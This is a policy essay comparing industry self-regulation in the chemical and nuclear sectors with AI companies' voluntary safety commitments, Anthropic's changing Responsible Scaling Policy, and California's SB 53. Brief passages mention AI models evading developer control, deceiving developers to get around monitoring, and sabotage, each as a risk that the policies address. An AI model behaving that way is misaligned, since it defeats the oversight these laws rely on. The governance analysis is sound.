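In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, in 1990, and 160 by 1996. The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which facilities must report their emissions. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for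 its size and line of business. A firm's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by size.

Firms with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members in 1990. Over the following years, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Improvement sped up after 1990, but the acceleration came from firms outside the program.

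King and Lenox found no benefit from membership in any version of their analysis, but their finding that members improved more slowly is less certain. When they allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though that test relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

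King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. A company with a poor record could benefit from the program's good name without doing the work, which made it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad. However, King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

By 2002 the program had replaced its old codes with a management system and added a compulsory security program with third-party verification, according to an industry reply to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with helping the program achieve its promise. This is evidence of better rules, but not yet of lower emissions. An auditor can confirm that a plant has a management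 system or secure gates even if the company has set itself an easy pollution target. AI developers could have the same problem if auditors check compliance with frameworks that demand little.

### Nuclear operators and a regulator in the background

American nuclear operators also inspected each other, with much better results. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which included staff from other operators, visited each plant and graded it, and chief executives learned how their plants compared. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. He judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

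INPO had other sources of pressure besides embarrassment. The industry's own insurer made INPO membership a condition of coverage. INPO was also backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could shut down a plant and which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant. Each time, the NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

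A backstop can be effective even with only two referrals in about twenty years. In the two-developer example, neither developer breaches if the expected penalty is large enough, so no one is punished. But a law that everyone ignores may also produce no penalties, so the number of cases doesn't show whether a threat is effective. It helps to ask what a company would expect to happen after a breach. A nuclear operator knew that experienced inspectors would probably find a breach and could report it to an agency with the power to close the plant.

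Nuclear operators also faced less competition because of government regulation, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to one that spent less. In addition, INPO had fewer participating companies than Responsible Care. With only two programs to compare, it is hard to know how much of INPO's success was due to the regulator. King and Lenox hypothesize that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders". They do not limit these outsiders to governments, and suggest private certifiers, the press and campaign groups as candidates.

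### Pledges made to head off a law

Companies may also make promises in order to avoid future regulation. Jennifer Nash, writing for the National Academies, found that trade associations' environmental codes arose in industries that citizens and government thought unsafe or untrustworthy.

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), by the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli, models a regulator offering a company a voluntary agreement. If the company refuses, the legislature may impose a stricter or more expensive rule. The company accepts only if the agreement's cost is no more than the rule's cost multiplied by the chance that the rule passes.

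For example, suppose that a law would require a safety effort of 10 and that an effort of a costs a² under the law, but half as much if the company can choose its own methods. The law would then cost it 100. If the chance of a law is q, the company will accept a voluntary effort of up to √(200q):

- at a 50 percent chance, it will go up to 10, as much as the law would require;
- at 10 percent, up to about 4.5;
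- at 2 percent, up to 2.

The regulator may get less than this maximum. If the chance of a law is 10 percent, the average effort without a deal is only 1, so a regulator in a weak bargaining position might accept anything above that. The resulting pledge would be weak even if the company kept it fully. If the chance of a law is above 50 percent, the company would accept more than the law demands, because the voluntary route is cheaper.

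In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett model the threat of regulation as coming from voters, who have to spend time and money organizing before they can get a law passed. Companies regulate themselves just enough that organizing isn't worthwhile, so they have to do more when it is easier for voters to organize. In US data on toxic releases, they found that companies cut emissions more where membership in conservation groups, their measure of the threat, was higher.

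An industry has to act together to head off a law. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that the consequences of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry. A company that does nothing still benefits if its rivals' good behavior prevents legislation, so the threat of regulation can recreate the dilemma it was supposed to solve. This should be less of a problem for a handful of AI developers than for 1,500 chemical firms, since one conspicuous breach could be enough to revive a bill.

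Companies also lose their reason to keep a pledge of this kind once the threat of regulation is gone. They made the 2023 commitments while dealing with an administration that favored legislation. In March 2026 the White House instead recommended overriding state AI laws and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification, as Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The models predict that voluntary measures will weaken after such a change, at least where no other government credibly threatens to regulate. This would be hard to prove from the AI record, because competition and AI capabilities were changing too.

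### What companies disclosed about the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company got a point for an item if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the item described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

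The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest with 13, though it had signed less than six months earlier. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 for the others.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only 17 percent is possible given those scores. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws had the next lowest average, at 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

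The best result, 92 percent for marking AI-generated audio and images, overstates compliance because it includes the half of the companies that made no such models and had nothing to mark. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent, still higher than for any other promise. Every company reported what its models could do, but a company with a product to sell would do that without a pledge.

Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed, and a company can do more than it discloses. This matters most for the security of model weights, where a detailed account of the defenses could help a thief, so a zero may mean either poor security or sensible secrecy. In other places the scoring was generous, because a company got credit for a helpful step even if it was doing something contradictory elsewhere.

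The scores also don't measure the pledge's effect. The companies that signed first scored highest, but their existing practices may already have been closest to the list. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members on emissions that federal law required both to report. AI has no equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory, so researchers have to rely largely on what companies choose to publish.

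### Safety frameworks on paper and in use

Outsiders can easily check whether the Seoul signatories have published safety frameworks, as they promised to do. By METR's count, at least eight of the twenty had not done so in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 scorecard lists two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), as still having no published framework. Mistral told Axios that the scorecard penalizes companies like itself that release their models' weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to build in (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but every Seoul signatory promised to publish a framework.

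The frameworks that do exist leave much unspecified. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall isn't due to technical difficulty. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. In many of the frameworks, companies write only that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, which makes it difficult to tell later whether they kept their promises.

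These scores rate the texts, not what companies did. The Future of Life Institute tried to cover conduct as well, and lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. But it relies mainly on public information and companies' survey answers, and says it has to assume official reports are truthful.

It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the promises depend on what competitors do. A company that rewrites a promise can comply fully with the new version, so a scorecard that checks only whether companies follow their current texts would not show the change.

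Evidence of whether developers keep their pledges comes mostly from individual releases. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, xAI released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

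Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, Google released a version of its Deep Think reasoning mode that scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first pointed to the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro, then added that it had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

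Google may well have run adequate tests, and xAI may have had a reasonable case for an exception, but neither had to convince anyone outside the company before releasing its model.

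## Company safety policies written as drafts for law

Some of the people behind the first safety frameworks expected governments to take over enforcement. In November 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the AI Safety Summit in Britain that policies like his company's were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He hoped that companies would improve on one another's versions and that governments would turn the best parts into testing and auditing rules with real oversight, rather than copy Anthropic's text word for word.

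A company that tries a rule on itself can find out whether the rule works before anyone can be fined for breaking it. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, called for tests every three months and a sixfold margin between the models it tested and those that would be dangerous. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, and its methods could not establish the margin with confidence, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. If the original numbers had been in a statute, a legislature would have had to amend it to make the same changes.

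A prototype also gives lawmakers something to copy. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its RSP, noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that California, New York and the European Union had since begun to require frameworks. Those governments mostly copied the duty to write and publish a framework. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0, saw no law close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause where they are missing.

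Anthropic has also drafted legislation more directly. After a draft federal bill leaked in October 2026, the head of its federal affairs team said the company had translated its policy proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objects that a company's opening offer can anchor everything that follows.

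Karnofsky hoped that companies' voluntary practices would become the minimum for regulation. If political support for reducing AI risk was strong, lawmakers would require more than companies already did. If it was weak, the voluntary practices might be the best anyone could get. He has since concluded that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do than what none of them has tried. By that reasoning, a strict law is more likely if companies keep up burdensome practices than if they drop them.

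### The promise to pause and its exception for rivals

Until 2026, Anthropic built its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) on if-then promises. Each level of capability called for a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and Anthropic was to pause if it reached the capability before the safeguards were ready. In version 2.2 (2025), the company still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025, with stronger controls against theft of model weights and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more about the models.

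The promise always had an exception, which widened over time, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, even if that developer was not a bad actor and catastrophe was not imminent. Anthropic would then also invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

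So any careless rival near the frontier could release Anthropic from its promise. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the pause was binding. Williams and Freund criticize Anthropic for not correcting them.

### What Anthropic will do alone and what it asks of everyone

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic said it rewrote the policy in response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

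Anthropic therefore split the policy in two. One column of a table summarizes what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and another summarizes what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The second column often refers to Security Level 4 (SL4), a standard from the research institute RAND for protecting model weights from theft by state-level attackers.

| What AI models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
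|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make new ones | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same case for well-resourced attackers, probably with SL4 security |
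| Sabotage organizations that rely on them | Report on the models, the monitoring and the risk | Argue strongly that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test models' tendencies and publish the findings | SL4 security, plus strong arguments that insiders cannot misuse the models and that the models lack dangerous goals |

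Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee that it will. For the most dangerous models, its commitments fall short of its recommendations. At the last threshold, for example, it promises research into better security but only recommends SL4. The "insiders" in that recommendation include the company's own chief executive.

A rule that applied to every developer would make some of these measures cheaper. Anthropic recommends enough security to stop the strongest plausible attacker outside any credible safety regime. If the leading developers all belonged to such a regime, they would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. Anthropic concludes that third parties should probably govern all the relevant developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough.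 This would be more like requiring a drug maker to get approval before selling a drug than like fining a company for breaking a promise.

### The promises that depend on competitors

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which have reached the threshold for automated research.

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
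- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is what a company would offer in an assurance game. But Anthropic requires strong evidence that the others are careful, and one careless company is enough to cancel the promise. Suppose it has five competitors and gives each an independent 90 percent chance of having strong safety measures. The chance that all five do is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, which is too low to meet that requirement.

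Anthropic's promise to delay does not cover the most important case, when the race is close and even one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. A government that inspected every developer could supply some of that information, and might bring the promise into force without fining anyone.

### Publication in place of a pause

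Anthropic's new publication duties include maintaining a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable. It grades its own progress. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set out in February 2026 to build an internal method for getting past its weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find such flaws. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reports that it completed the goal on 6 October 2026. The goals are not hard commitments, and the company can change them, though it says it will try to avoid lowering one simply because it cannot reach it.

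Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks, explaining whether the benefits of going ahead justify the danger. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August presents the case on misaligned models as a chain of numbered claims. It also includes a section on limitations and a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the assessment.

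The old exception for rivals remains here in a different form. Anthropic may conclude that the industry is imposing a high risk and still go ahead, partly because its own models add relatively little to that risk. It must then describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what good going ahead would do, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

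Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted it so heavily that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own leaders and trustees decide whether the redactions are that heavy.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, and he defends it as an improvement rather than a regrettable necessity. His strongest argument is that the old policy made it harder to assess models honestly, because a finding that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he describes enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked the capabilities or that its safeguards were on track.

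The upper safeguards were also out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the thresholds that required them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed thieves in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. RAND describes its highest security level as currently impossible. With such remote goals, Karnofsky says, staff could either work on long shots or make small improvements and hope the threshold stayed far away. In his experience, hard but achievable goals work better. The ASL-3 filters needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he credits the RSP with getting it.

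He also doubts that one company pausing alone would have persuaded anyone. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models added little to the risk of biological attack. More than nine months later, even after supporting a large laboratory trial, it could not show that the risk was high either. A company that pauses when the evidence is this inconclusive may seem to be raising a false alarm.

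Anthropic officially blames a collective action problem, but Karnofsky does not think the race is mainly a coordination problem. He thinks that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If those companies also prefer racing to mutual restraint, the situation is closer to the deadlock described earlier than to a prisoner's dilemma. No conditional promise from Anthropic would win them over, and a law that restrained them would have to overcome their opposition. Both explanations support government enforcement, but only Anthropic's suggests that the industry would welcome it.

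### Withdrawing the promise before a law replaced it

The companies that signed the White House list in 2023 intended to keep their promises until regulation took over, but Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when, by its own account, safety had gained little traction in federal politics. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the result "no commitments, only statements of intent" and regards the experiment in voluntary self-government as over. He accepts that admitting this is better than pretending otherwise, but argues that the old promises worked because Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious matter, and that it no longer does.

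Williams and Freund also began with a rather negative view. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a report admitting high risk will cause less alarm than a broken promise to pause. They worry that other companies will cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything in return. They also argue that if Anthropic really believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

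They ended up more positive. In their view, Anthropic had three choices when it could not meet its own standard: pause and fall behind, invoke the exception and insist that its models added little risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

That is a good defense of the company's candor, but it does less to defend the RSP as a prototype for law. Lawmakers who use it as a model can now copy a reporting system and some modest minimum safeguards, but no duty to stop. Karnofsky recognizes that regulators could conclude either that the industry's grander recommendations are empty talk or that companies cannot keep the risk low without help from the law, and he thinks both are mostly true. However, Anthropic had never put the upper safeguards into practice, so in February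 2026 it gave up a promise rather than a working example.

Williams and Freund suggest that the company could have kept a higher minimum safety standard with little sacrifice, for instance by committing to minimum staffing for its safety goals or requiring board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability. Neither commitment would have depended on what competitors did.

### Later versions and the automated-research threshold

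Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, stated explicitly that the company could pause in circumstances the policy did not cover. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, requires the company to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. But it also reduces the group guaranteed access to the full text, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

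Some of these changes strengthen outside scrutiny and others loosen the rules. Anthropic's board approves them all after consulting the trust, and nobody outside the company can veto them. A legislature would have taken longer to pass five sets of amendments, good or bad.

The threshold for automated research proved especially hard to define, and Anthropic rewrote it in both April and July. It can be met if AI progress runs at twice its normal pace, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July the company added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been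 far slower without AI.

Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

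Karnofsky had expected the old policy to require a pause or slowdown at a comparable threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead follows its own plan, which includes security research, logging and reports. The episode gives some support to his argument about honesty, since the company declared the threshold based on a forecast when it could have waited for firmer evidence. But a declaration is easier to make when it has smaller consequences, and METR's review may have added pressure. Outsiders cannot properly check the forecast, because Anthropic has withheld some of the figures behind it.

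On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Karnofsky had not believed that any frontier company would slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like this one. The pause is narrower than the one in the old RSP, which covered training as well as release, and Anthropic can end it at any time. Still, lawmakers find it easier to copy something a company has done than something it has promised. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's recent voluntary steps as a start on following the legislation he proposes, so in this case the proposed law came before the company practice.

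### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat careless rivals

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their safeguards depend on competitors. OpenAI added a clause on rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, two months after Google DeepMind added a looser one to its Frontier Safety Framework. The table compares both clauses with Anthropic's current rule on going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high.

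| | What triggers a loosening | Who decides | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | High risk across the industry, to which Anthropic argues its own models add relatively little | The board and the trust, if the argument plays a major role | A Risk Report, possibly redacted, with a comparison of competitors and an account of its advocacy |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Confirmation that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An acknowledgment of the change, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's |
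| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers' failure to adopt similar safeguards | Not specified in the clause | Nothing specified in the clause |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest. It lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards only after a rival has acted, and only if OpenAI judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind warned only that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them, which is hard to break but also hard to rely on. Each of the three companies judges for itself whether its condition has been met.

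One company's use of its clause can also trigger another's. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, and all three companies are at 8 when a careless developer releases a dangerous model at 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 if it judged that this added little to the overall risk. Google DeepMind could then cite two developers without similar protections as a reason to lower its own. Anthropic could no longer claim strong evidence that all its competitors were careful, so its promise to match them would lapse. All three companies could end up far below 8 without breaking their promises.

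A legal minimum of 6 for every developer would stop this at the start, because the careless company could not lawfully release its model at 2. But lawmakers would have to set that minimum themselves, and by Karnofsky's reasoning they are much more likely to choose 6 while the leading companies are still at 8 than after those companies have dropped to 3.

A statute that only requires each company to follow its own framework would not solve the problem, because a company that uses an exception in its framework is still following it. The law's effect also depends on which document it enforces. Anthropic meets its obligations in California through a separate compliance document and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which contains its promises about competitors, as a voluntary policy.

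## How California's SB 53 holds a company to its own framework

SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 because he found it too burdensome, according to the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). He then asked a working group for recommendations, and SB 53 grew out of its report. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

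*Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of legislation up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that in other states, too, the most demanding proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. SB 53 fits that pattern. Leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks, and the law makes each company legally answerable for its own.

### Which developers and dangers the law covers

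Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that will pass 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. The $500 million revenue threshold for a large frontier developer applies to the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue.

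Only large developers must have a framework, and only they face the civil penalty. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. A newcomer with a huge training run and little revenue can therefore avoid both the framework requirement and the penalty until the year after its revenue passes $500 million. Companies in a mutual pledge have good reason to worry about such a rival.

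The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model that:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or
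- evades the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out some very large harms. If models stole $20 million in each of a hundred unconnected thefts, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold. A $5 billion cyberattack by a criminal gang using a model as its assistant would not seem to count either, because people were directing it.

### What a large developer must publish and report

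The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects. They include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from using its models internally. The legislature left the choice of approach to the company.

The main duties have these deadlines:

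| What the developer must do | By when | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Review its framework and update it as appropriate | At least once a year | The public |
| Publish a materially changed framework and a justification | Within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a report on a new or substantially modified model, with summaries of its risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them | By the day of release | The public |
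| Summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

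The company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The summaries of internal-use assessments give the state a partial view of models that nobody outside the company can see. The act does not specify what an assessment should contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on this and propose, in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, that developers cover each model's capabilities, internal uses, safeguards and governance. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Confidentiality avoids the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams that know how close the race is take fewer precautions, but it also prevents the summaries from reassuring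 a competitor.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovered foreign spies had copied its best model would not have to tell California under this part of the law if nobody had yet been harmed. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury, provided that the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

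California has no inspectors to check whether companies follow their frameworks, so it depends heavily on employees to report violations. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act. Breaking the framework is a violation, so the law protects a tester who reports that the company skipped a promised test. If the company fires the tester and the tester shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety incidents do not get these protections, but California's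 general whistleblower law still applies to them.

### Private rules with a public penalty

A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. A company that kept a mutual pledge has no claim under the act against a rival that broke it.

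Under SB 53, a company has a defense for a false statement if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. The act has no such defense for failing to follow the framework, so even an honest mistake could be a violation, though the penalty would presumably be small. Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a company violating its own framework.

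This arrangement, in which a company writes its own rules and the state punishes it for breaking them, is a form of enforced self-regulation, a term from the criminologist John Braithwaite. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) describes a system in which each company would write rules suited to its own business, and a public agency would approve them or send them back for being too weak. The company would pay for its own inspectors, whose head would have to tell the agency whenever management overruled them. Government inspectors would check that the company's inspectors were doing their job, and breaking an approved rule would be an offense.

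Braithwaite expected the rules to fit each company better than a general statute could, and to change faster. He thought managers would feel more committed to rules they had written, and that a company's own inspectors would catch more violations than visiting officials because they would know where to look. He also saw drawbacks. An agency would have to approve a great many rulebooks, a company's inspectors could never be fully independent of it, and companies would write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law.

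SB 53 keeps the privately written rules and the public penalty but omits the agency's approval and the inspectors. Approval was Braithwaite's main protection against weak rules, and it would be relatively cheap to provide here because only a handful of companies are concerned. Cost is a much more serious objection when thousands of factories each write their own rulebook.

### How a company can lawfully drop a safeguard

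Suppose developer A has filed a framework promising to give outside testers six weeks to try to break its filters before it releases any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. On 1 March, just as A is about to hand such a model to the testers, its rival B releases a comparable one with weaker filters. A now wants to release its own model immediately.

If a company does not complete the tests its framework requires and has not changed the framework, it violates SB 53, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company also announces that it completed the tests, that false statement is a further violation. Safety staff who report these violations have legal protection.

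A can avoid most of this by changing the framework first. If it deletes the six-week test on 2 March and releases the model on 3 March, it has until 1 April to publish the new framework with a justification. The act does not define an adequate justification, and A does not need an official to approve the one it gives. A could write that B had already released a comparable model, so further delay would do little to reduce the overall risk.

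The act allows a company to lower its own standard, because it sets no minimum for the safeguards in a framework. It also does not forbid the release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Company A must publish a report by 3 March that explains how far outside evaluators were involved with the model. An attentive reader might notice that the six-week test was missing, but the change would already have taken effect.

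The attorney general might argue that the old framework still bound A on 3 March because it was the one on A's website, and that leaving it there was misleading. A could reply that the 30-day period would be pointless if a change took effect only on publication. The text supports either reading. A cautious company would publish the new framework before the release, which might delay the release by a day.

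If A's framework already had an exception for careless rivals, A could skip even that step.

For a mutual pledge, then, the size of the fine matters less than how much a company loses by withdrawing openly. A company that no longer wants to keep a promise can break it secretly and risk a penalty, or withdraw it publicly and risk criticism. It will presumably choose whichever it expects to hurt less. In the earlier example with two developers, an expected penalty above 2 was enough to prevent a breach. But if A loses only 0.5 by withdrawing openly, no fine will hold it to the pledge.

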